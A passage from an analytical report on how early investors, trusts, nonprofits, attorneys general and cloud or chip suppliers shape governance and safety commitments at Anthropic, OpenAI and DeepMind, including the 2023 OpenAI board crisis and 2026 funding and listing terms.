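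A critic in the same exchange thought Anthropic's executives greatly influenced the trust's choices, whatever was written in the documents. Trustees had appointed directors late and left seats empty, and the directors they chose had other jobs and little expertise in AI safety. The critic still considered Anthropic the best-governed company trying to build human-level AI, but credited its executives for this.

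The charter adds to the case against the trust. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees therefore went about five months without the majority they were entitled to. They could have filled the seat if a serious dispute had come up, but if they had been worried about losing control, they would probably have filled it sooner.

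The trustees have also changed. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, ran a research group that studied how to keep AI systems under human control. He left in 2024, and by the listing the only original trustee remaining was Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

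A person who has run a central bank knows something about resisting pressure from powerful people, which could be more useful to a trustee than technical knowledge. But trustees can ask experts about a dangerous decision only if they recognize that it is dangerous, and a part-time trustee from another field might not recognize one in time.

Secrecy has made the argument harder to settle. Just before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic hadn't disclosed. As loops reads the charter, it only required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a powerful enough model to someone else. The trust could then act through its directors. It was also a party to an unpublished voting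 agreement, which might have limited whom it could appoint.

Neither the defenders nor the critics point to a case where the trustees forced Anthropic's leaders to do something those leaders opposed. The lack of such a case could mean that the trustees are weak, or that they are strong but agree with the founders. The trust would be easier to judge if it appointed a director the executives didn't want, or removed one they wanted to keep.

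### The promise to pause

Two decisions in 2026 tested Anthropic's mission more directly. The first concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company should have in place before developing more powerful models. The original 2023 version said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Ulysses' crew tied him so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens.

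A company can change a policy it wrote itself. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with one that no longer committed it to pausing unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that a pause by one careful company would mostly help less careful rivals. Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus eight months later. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow the development of the most advanced AI on its own, and that most measures to slow it would have to apply across the industry.

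This is Hart and Zingales's case of the clean company with one dirty rival. Someone who cares a lot about AI safety could honestly support the change. But a company that only wanted to avoid losing money would make the same argument, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

Anthropic also announced its $30 billion Series G round that February. The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change, and competition is enough to explain the change. Investors may not have needed to ask, since executives about to raise that much money would have known that a promise to stop work could worry investors.

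Tallinn, Anthropic's first lead investor, was disappointed in 2023 when the company didn't sign the letter calling for a pause. By 2026, it had also weakened its own promise to pause, moving further from his position on slowing down.

### The conflict with the defense department

The second test came in the same month, when the US defense department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as the government.

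Reuters reported in March that some investors were pressing for a calmer approach to the dispute. That is the clearest sign of investor pressure in either test, but those investors may not have wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Anthropic sued the government instead of giving way. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the department's action was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

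Shareholders aren't the only threat to a company's mission. Neither a trust nor a special class of shares can stop a government from punishing a company for its policies. *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, made the broader point in June, but its claim that the Pentagon "captured the mission before Wall Street had a chance" looks premature after the ruling.

Anthropic accepted a serious risk to its revenue to keep its restrictions, which is better evidence that its mission has survived than any clause in its charter. Keeping them may not have cost its shareholders much in the end. In May, while the dispute was still going on, investors valued the company at $965 billion, more than twice what they had in February. Some customers and employees probably admired the stand. A refusal that clearly made Anthropic poorer for years would be more informative.

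### Who inherited the first investors' influence

Most of the first investors' influence passed to the founders. They already ran the company day to day, and the listing gave them a majority of the general vote. In both of the 2026 tests, Anthropic did what its founders publicly defended. If the first investors had been ordinary venture firms, founders with the same beliefs might well have made the same choices.

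The trust took over the first investors' role on the board. The Series A documents already provided for an early version of the trust, so the arrangement has lasted through several rounds in which those investors' votes became trivial. This fits the legal-design view well. But Anthropic says it had been developing the idea since its founding, and nothing in its account suggests that Tallinn or Moskovitz had to insist on it. They may have helped mainly by being willing to accept it when other investors might have objected.

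Ordinary venture investors gained less control than the dilution view implies. Spark's partner held a board seat for years, but the founders gained the power to choose who fills it at the listing. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of the company but have no general voting rights, so their investments didn't bring the control that usually comes with shares.

The company has even taken over part of the first investors' role as donors. Anthropic put about 847 million Class N shares, worth around $70 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund that can give to nonprofits or support the mission in other ways. If the founders keep their promises, they will give away shares worth roughly another $110 billion. Tallinn's plan to spend his returns on AI safety may still do a great deal of good, because neither the fund nor the founders have to spend their money on AI safety. But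 anyone who invested mainly to put Anthropic's profits to good use would now be giving alongside much larger donors.

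## OpenAI and DeepMind after their early backers

Unlike Anthropic's first investors, who owned shares, OpenAI's first backers donated to a charity and received none, so they had no stake for later funding rounds to dilute. DeepMind, a London AI lab, had early shareholders, including Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, but they lost their say in the company all at once when Google bought it in 2014.

### What a donor can enforce

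OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its filing with California's charity regulator (OpenAI, 2017) describes it as a "non-stock corporation", meaning it has no shares. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave only about $130 million. Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, so together they supplied roughly half the donations.

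Suppose the vaccine company had started as a charity and its first backer had donated the $5 million. The donor would have no vote and couldn't sue the directors as a shareholder can. The charity would have to spend the money on its stated purpose, but the state's attorney general normally enforces that, rather than the donor. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

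Donors can get more than this if they ask before they give. They can restrict the gift to a particular use, pay in installments, reserve the right to reclaim the money, or ask for a board seat. Having such terms in writing gives a donor a much better chance in court. Without them, a donor's main power is the ability to withhold future donations.

### Musk's departure and his lawsuit

Musk tried to use his funding as leverage over OpenAI. In 2017, the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could raise more money, and Musk wanted control of it. Early the next year, he proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018 and stopped funding the lab. His leverage depended on OpenAI having no other source of money, and within a year and a half it had funding from Microsoft. Musk's exit probably hastened the shift toward a for-profit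 structure that he later sued over.

In a 2024 lawsuit, Musk claimed that his donations to OpenAI had created a charitable trust. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaking that trust and sought $150 billion in damages, according to Finet, a writer for the legal site FindLaw. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations had come without conditions, according to The Decoder.

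The trial didn't settle which side was right. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The jurors found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*), and the verdict still stood in late 2026.

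A deadline for suing is hard on people who give money for a mission. Unlike a creditor, who knows the day a bill fell due, a donor who sees a charity create a for-profit company can't easily tell whether it is abandoning the mission or finding a way to pay for it. The time to sue may run out before the answer is clear. Musk isn't the ideal person to make this complaint, because he had founded a competing AI company, xAI, the year before he sued.

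Elon Musk also tried to buy the control he couldn't enforce as an early backer. In February 2025, a group he led offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the board rejected the offer. An early backer's lack of power can protect or endanger a mission, depending on what the backer wants by then.

### The $30 million grant that came with a board seat

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gained more influence for its money. In March 2017, it agreed to give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. That was sensible, since OpenAI had much richer backers.

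A seat on a nonprofit's board suits a mission-aligned backer because a director's duty is to the mission, so they can oppose a profitable plan without failing any shareholders. But a nonprofit's directors usually choose their own successors, so a donor can't count on passing the seat to a colleague.

Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit company and took its first billion from Microsoft. He left in 2021, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, was starting Anthropic with other people who had left OpenAI. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year and went on to be one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. If the grant had a lasting effect on OpenAI, it was probably through people, as the relationship view predicts. But Toner was also a specialist in AI policy, and the board might have chosen her without the grant.

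### Investors with a ceiling and no votes

Donations couldn't pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted, so in March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI planned lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit governed the company. Only a minority of its directors could own a stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments in the spirit of a donation.

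Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, more than seven times what all the donors had given, and added more in 2021 and 2023. Fortune (2025) puts the total at over $13 billion. Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of that by March 2026, according to a post on Bubbles about Microsoft's accounts, and the rest was still promised. None of this money gave Microsoft a vote on who ran OpenAI, which makes the case a strong example for the legal-design view.

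### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members by then. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Toner, the technology executive Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Three directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

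On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders used those votes to dismiss Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them, and to remove Brockman as chair. Microsoft found out only shortly before the public did. Brockman and some senior researchers resigned that day.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

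In a letter released on Monday, staff threatened to follow Altman unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

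No one could legally overrule the four directors during those five days, which gave them bargaining power. Altman returned without his board seat and accepted an outside investigation, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board. But Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months later, after the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that his conduct hadn't required his removal.

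It isn't clear that Altman's dismissal was a dispute over the mission. WilmerHale attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The two accounts overlap, because directors can't oversee a mission if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

According to the superstakeholder argument, employees signed the letter to defend their shares, but the directors also made it easy to side with Altman. They explained very little, so people deciding whether to quit had mostly heard from those who wanted him back. If the board had published a specific, serious charge on the Friday, it might have kept more of the staff, though a supplier would still have been offering jobs to anyone who left.

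### Why investors wanted a new structure

The dispute over Altman led OpenAI to start restructuring, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors had good reason to want a change, because four directors they couldn't vote out had nearly driven away most of the company's staff.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the company into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit would have become a separate charity whose work had no explicit connection to AI safety. In a letter to California's attorney general the following May, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to. But that month it also announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to pressure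 from the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

Investors also used their control over future funding to push for the restructuring. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made $22.5 billion conditional on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Fortune reports that nearly a year of talks with Microsoft had been the main obstacle to the restructuring. The original donors had no comparable role in the bargaining.

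### What the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft got roughly 27%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at 32.5% excluding the effect of recent funding rounds.

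Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. In exchange, the nonprofit lost its claim to everything above the profit caps. Whether that was a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If V is the total value paid to all owners and C is the most that capped investors and employees could have received, a simplified version of the two arrangements is

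old claim = V − C (or nothing, if V is below C)

new claim = 0.26 × V

The two are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74. Suppose the capped claims came to $1 trillion.

| Total value paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

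The new arrangement is therefore better for the foundation if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse if it does spectacularly well. The break-even point would be lower if the capped claims came to less than $1 trillion. Mowshowitz, who thought the nonprofit had held most of the company's potential profits, argued against the trade in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

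The foundation has a warrant, a right to obtain shares later on set terms, that gives it some of that lost upside. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI hasn't published how many shares the foundation would then get.

The warrant also gives the foundation a financial reason to favor fast growth, which a safety-minded overseer may sometimes have to prevent. The nonprofits behind Compartamos had a similar conflict of interest.

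### What the foundation kept

The foundation's power to choose directors comes from its Class N shares, not its 26% stake. These shares are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only the foundation's board can give them up. The foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as "sole", so others may share it.

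The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself or change its mission. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares and, generally, to create other shares that vote on directors. These vetoes would have been far more useful to the vaccine company's first investor than standard venture vetoes, which mostly protect money.

The attorneys general added their own conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of 20 concessions. The foundation also keeps a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.

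The foundation's control over the company is weak because the two boards are mostly the same people. OpenAI lists eight foundation directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sit on the company's board. Replacing the company's directors would take five of the eight votes, so at least four people would have to vote against a board they belong to. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try to impose a decision, but it failed, so the attempt does little to weaken his point.

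Delaware required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, has since joined the foundation's board and safety committee, and will attend the company's board meetings without a vote (OpenAI Foundation). California asked in its memorandum for an existing director to leave the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards more than adding someone new. Two other recruits, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards.

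Unlike the donors, the attorneys general can enforce these terms. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. An attorney general who objected might have to go to court, because the notice requirement doesn't include a veto. Attorneys general are also elected officials with other priorities. The first numbered commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the opening paragraphs emphasize jobs and tax revenue. An attorney general acting on humanity's behalf could still care more about a governor's race or a threat to move to Texas than about a dispute over model testing.

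### Stakes after the 2026 rounds

OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in a round completed in March 2026. Published figures for ownership stakes after the round differ.

| Holder | October 2025 | Leaked ownership table, April 2026 | Later 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 25.8% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About 27% | 23.3% |
| SoftBank | Included in "others" | About 12% | Included in "others" |
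| Others | 47% | About 36% | 54.2% |

According to Circlo, the leaked table lists Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about $228 billion and SoftBank's at $99.3 billion. Dividing these by the $852 billion valuation gives stakes of about 27% and 12%. Microsoft's accounts for the end of March also put its stake at about 27%, but they may not reflect the whole round.

The later estimate looks more plausible. New shares worth $122 billion would make up about 14% of a company worth $852 billion, which would reduce a 26% stake to 22.3% and a 27% stake to 23.1%. The leaked table may have combined old percentages with the new valuation. The foundation's latest stake is therefore probably between 22% and 23%, and it has the same right to appoint the directors as it had at 26%.

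OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described it as on track for a listing that could be among the largest ever, though it was still private in late 2026. Venture investors' special rights usually end when a company lists, but nothing in California's memorandum ends the Class N rights at that point. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI's revenue was flat from September to November and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. If that continues, investors may ask for more in return for funding the next round.

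The foundation will also presumably have to sell shares to pay for much of the $25 billion it has promised for health research and for reducing the risks of AI. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.02% of those assets.

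Selling shares would harm the foundation less than it harms most early holders, because the foundation would keep its Class N rights. Selling might even help the foundation do its job of stopping an unsafe release, because it would have less reason to care about the company's value. Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about this same effect in founders who keep control while selling their shares.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

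Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Its early investors included Musk, Tallinn and Founders Fund, the venture firm of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Musk has said he invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money. Tallinn, who became a director, wanted to be close enough to the company to argue for caution.

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, according to news reports. Musk opposed the sale and reportedly tried to put together a rival bid with Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, but the founders chose Google. The sale ended the investors' votes, board seats and vetoes, but it gave them cash they could donate. Tallinn could spend his share on AI safety years before most people had heard of the subject.

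DeepMind's founders had asked for their own protections, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee its use of the technology and to keep DeepMind's work out of military projects. Google never disclosed who was on the board, which by later accounts met once, in 2015, at the offices of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk had backed DeepMind early but lost his influence there. He responded by helping to found and fund a competitor, OpenAI, a few months after the meeting, partly because he didn't want Google to control advanced AI. He later lost his influence at OpenAI too.

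DeepMind's founders spent years trying to win back some independence. Under one plan, DeepMind would have become a separate body with a legal form usually used by charities, while Google kept funding it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. By then, DeepMind depended on its owner's money and computers, and had lost about £477 million in 2019. It had little leverage over a parent company that already owned everything it made, beyond the threat that its researchers would leave.

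In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. In 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. The founders still got some of what they wanted. DeepMind released its predictions of the shapes of some 200 million proteins for free, biologists everywhere now use them, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for the work. But the release cost Google little and brought it a great deal of prestige, so it is weak evidence that Google would put DeepMind's mission ahead of its own interests.

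### Losing control in a sale and keeping it in law

Ben & Jerry's merger agreement protected its mission for two decades, whereas DeepMind's ethics board apparently met only once. Contract terms probably explain much of the difference. Ben & Jerry's directors had stated responsibilities and could at least go to court, while no one outside Google seems to have had the right to require another meeting of the ethics board. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed the sale to Google.

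Employees at both labs tried to influence company decisions. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, and Google kept them. At OpenAI, over 90% of employees signed a letter in 2023, when Microsoft had offered them all jobs. The two letters suggest that employees need broad support among their colleagues and another employer ready to hire them, and that appealing to the mission isn't enough. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by 2026, so no competitor could hire the whole staff as easily as Microsoft offered to in 2023. But losing fifty leading researchers might do nearly as much damage.

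The nonprofit's legal control of OpenAI still mattered after the 2023 dispute, because it was why OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general in 2025. The nonprofit, a charity, already owned the right to appoint directors, and the attorneys general had a duty to protect that right. They could therefore insist that the nonprofit keep it, and could demand a safety committee with power over releases. No official had a similar claim on DeepMind, whose shareholders had sold it to Google outright.

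## Whether cloud and chip companies gain influence without votes

Google had to buy all of DeepMind to control it. Google and Amazon hold large stakes in Anthropic without general voting rights. They also sell it chips and computing power, resell its models and offer competing models. If either company influences Anthropic, it probably does so as a supplier, distributor or lender.

### When an investor's other business helps

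Economists studied this mix of roles long before the AI labs existed. *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models an entrepreneur choosing between an ordinary venture firm and a strategic investor, which can help the startup but may have a conflict of interest. In the model, the best choice depends on how the startup's success would affect the strategic investor's other business.

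Suppose a maker of glass vials offers to invest in the vaccine company. The vial maker would sell more vials if the vaccine succeeded, so in Hellmann's model the company should take the investment. A drug maker that would lose a few sales to the vaccine is a worse choice than a venture firm, because it might hold back its help. If the vaccine would replace the drug maker's main product, Hellmann finds that the company should take money from both the venture firm, as lead investor, and the drug maker, as a passive co-investor. A passive stake gives the drug maker some reason to want the vaccine to succeed, but no part in running the company.

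Anthropic fits more than one of these cases. Its growth helps Amazon's cloud and chip businesses but hurts Amazon's Nova AI models. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's much more directly than Nova does. Anthropic put a partner from the venture firm Spark on its board and gave Google non-voting shares, which is close to what Hellmann recommends when an investor is a serious rival.

Other startups have been wary of strategic investors too. *Strategic Investing and Financial Contracting in Start-ups*, a study of corporate venture deals, found that startups charged corporate investors more for shares if those investors were competitors. Corporate investors that led a round also got fewer board seats. A strategic stake can lead to a takeover. Benson and Ziedonis (2010), in *Corporate Venture Capital and the Returns to Acquiring Portfolio Companies*, found that 61 leading corporate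 investors had already invested in one in five of the startups they bought between 1987 and 2003. Buying those startups lost money for the buyers' shareholders, although the same companies did well when they bought other startups.

Shares without votes can still change what a supplier wants. Suppose that releasing a model early would add $10 billion to a lab's value and lead the lab to buy another $4 billion of computing power, on which the supplier earns 30%. If the supplier is a cloud company with its own AI models, it would also lose $1 billion of profit to the lab.

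| Supplier | Gain on its shares | Profit on sales to the lab | Loss on its own AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with no shares | 0 | $1.2 billion | −$1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Cloud company with 14% | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | −$1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Chip company with 0.7% | $0.07 billion | $1.2 billion | 0 | $1.27 billion |

The chip company wants the early release whether or not it owns shares, which fits Weiss's point that suppliers profit in other ways. Nvidia is roughly in this position, because its $10 billion investment at Anthropic's listing bought about 0.7% of the company. The cloud company hardly cares about the release until it owns part of the lab. The superstakeholder argument may therefore apply better to suppliers that compete with the lab than to others.

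### Bills that fall due whatever happens

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a further $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums even if it doesn't use the computing power, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it.

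The promises are much larger than the investments that came with them. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's investment at about $18 billion, so Anthropic has promised Amazon at least six dollars for every dollar Amazon invested. Google has invested about $33 billion, including its purchase at the listing, and Anthropic has promised it nearly four dollars for every dollar invested.

Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion across all its suppliers, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, though it was growing very fast. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own bills are fixed, which would squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

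What Anthropic owes its suppliers can affect its decisions even if no supplier makes a threat. Its executives know that about $18 billion is due in an average quarter, and that the bill won't shrink if a cautious decision loses customers. This pressure is the most plausible way for suppliers to encourage growth.

Even with fixed bills, some delays cost little. A lab that holds back a new model can keep selling the old ones. It can also run safety tests on the idle chips at no extra charge, because it has already agreed to pay for them. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing, enough to make payments at the coming year's rate for about 20 months with no revenue. So the bills probably discourage a long pause in AI development much more than a delay of a few weeks.

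### Money that comes with conditions

Investors can also promise money and release it later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts that let Google tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, and that link some of Amazon's funding to computing capacity. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

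A revenue target may put more pressure on a careful lab than a fixed bill does. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and missed the target, it could lose both sales and funding. How much this matters depends on how demanding the targets are, and Anthropic blacked them out in the public versions of the contracts.

The listing weakened some of these conditions. Before it, Anthropic could still ask Google for another $20 billion if it met the terms. Google then bought $10 billion of shares, which halved that amount, and AMD paid $2.5 billion of its $5 billion early. Zinner calculates that $12.5 billion of conditional money became cash, and Anthropic has no further terms to meet for it.

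An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, which makes chips and other computing equipment. Under a March 2026 agreement, the subsidiary can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. A supplier that is also a major lender could have a lot of power if the borrower got into trouble, but would have little while the borrower could easily raise money elsewhere.

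Amazon lent money too, through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon can convert its notes at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when it made the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Public investors paid $83 a share. Amazon has converted only some of the notes, and converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6%. It can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%, and it chose not to waive that limit for the listing. Its reported stake is already above 12%, so the limit is presumably based on a different share count.

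Amazon's convertible notes from Anthropic don't give it votes, even after they convert to shares. Amazon could threaten to sell its shares to a competitor, as Knowlton did at craigslist, but the threat would be weaker at Anthropic because the founders control the general vote.

### Chips, customers and information

Money is less useful if a lab can't buy enough chips with it. Google and Amazon both design AI chips and have mostly rented them out through their own clouds. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another, so a lab that changes suppliers may have to rewrite some of its code. Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A supplier could hurt Anthropic without cutting it off, by delivering new capacity to someone else first.

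Cloud companies also control access to many of Anthropic's customers, who can buy its models through accounts they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), so it seems to have fallen over the summer.

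The cloud companies keep a fee on each sale. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these and similar partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that increase went to the three cloud companies, they kept at least a third of what their customers paid for Anthropic's models. A distributor with that much of the business could ask for a lower price, early access to a new model or a feature its own customers want.

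Suppliers also learn a lot about the labs. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, is based partly on private documents obtained from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff found that cloud companies could get information about their partners' models, development methods, finances and customers, and that some agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. They thought cloud companies might use this information to build competing products but didn't report that any had, though eBay had used craigslist's figures in much the same way.

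### Microsoft's changing rights at OpenAI

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI show that a company can gain a lot without votes, but can also lose some of it quickly. Before 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, sell OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and take a share of OpenAI's revenue.

One clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft favored the mission by excluding artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, from Microsoft's license. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, so it could have withheld the most powerful technology from Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor.

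In January 2025, OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was ready to supply. Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which let it match other suppliers' offers. Microsoft gave up that right too when OpenAI restructured in October. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products until 2032, including any it builds after reaching AGI. If OpenAI says it has reached AGI, a panel of independent experts must now confirm it.

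Microsoft lost power over where OpenAI buys computing capacity, and the nonprofit lost much of its power over who gets the technology. An early backer who cared about safety might have minded the nonprofit's loss more, although it did not involve shares or board seats.

OpenAI then added suppliers. It signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon in November 2025, and in 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $35 billion of that subject to conditions. Nvidia had announced in September 2025 that it might invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed data centers using Nvidia chips. Nvidia later invested $30 billion in an ordinary funding round instead.

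A lab can also become a shareholder in its supplier if the supplier wants its business badly enough. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing if OpenAI bought enough chips and AMD's share price rose far enough.

### What regulators found

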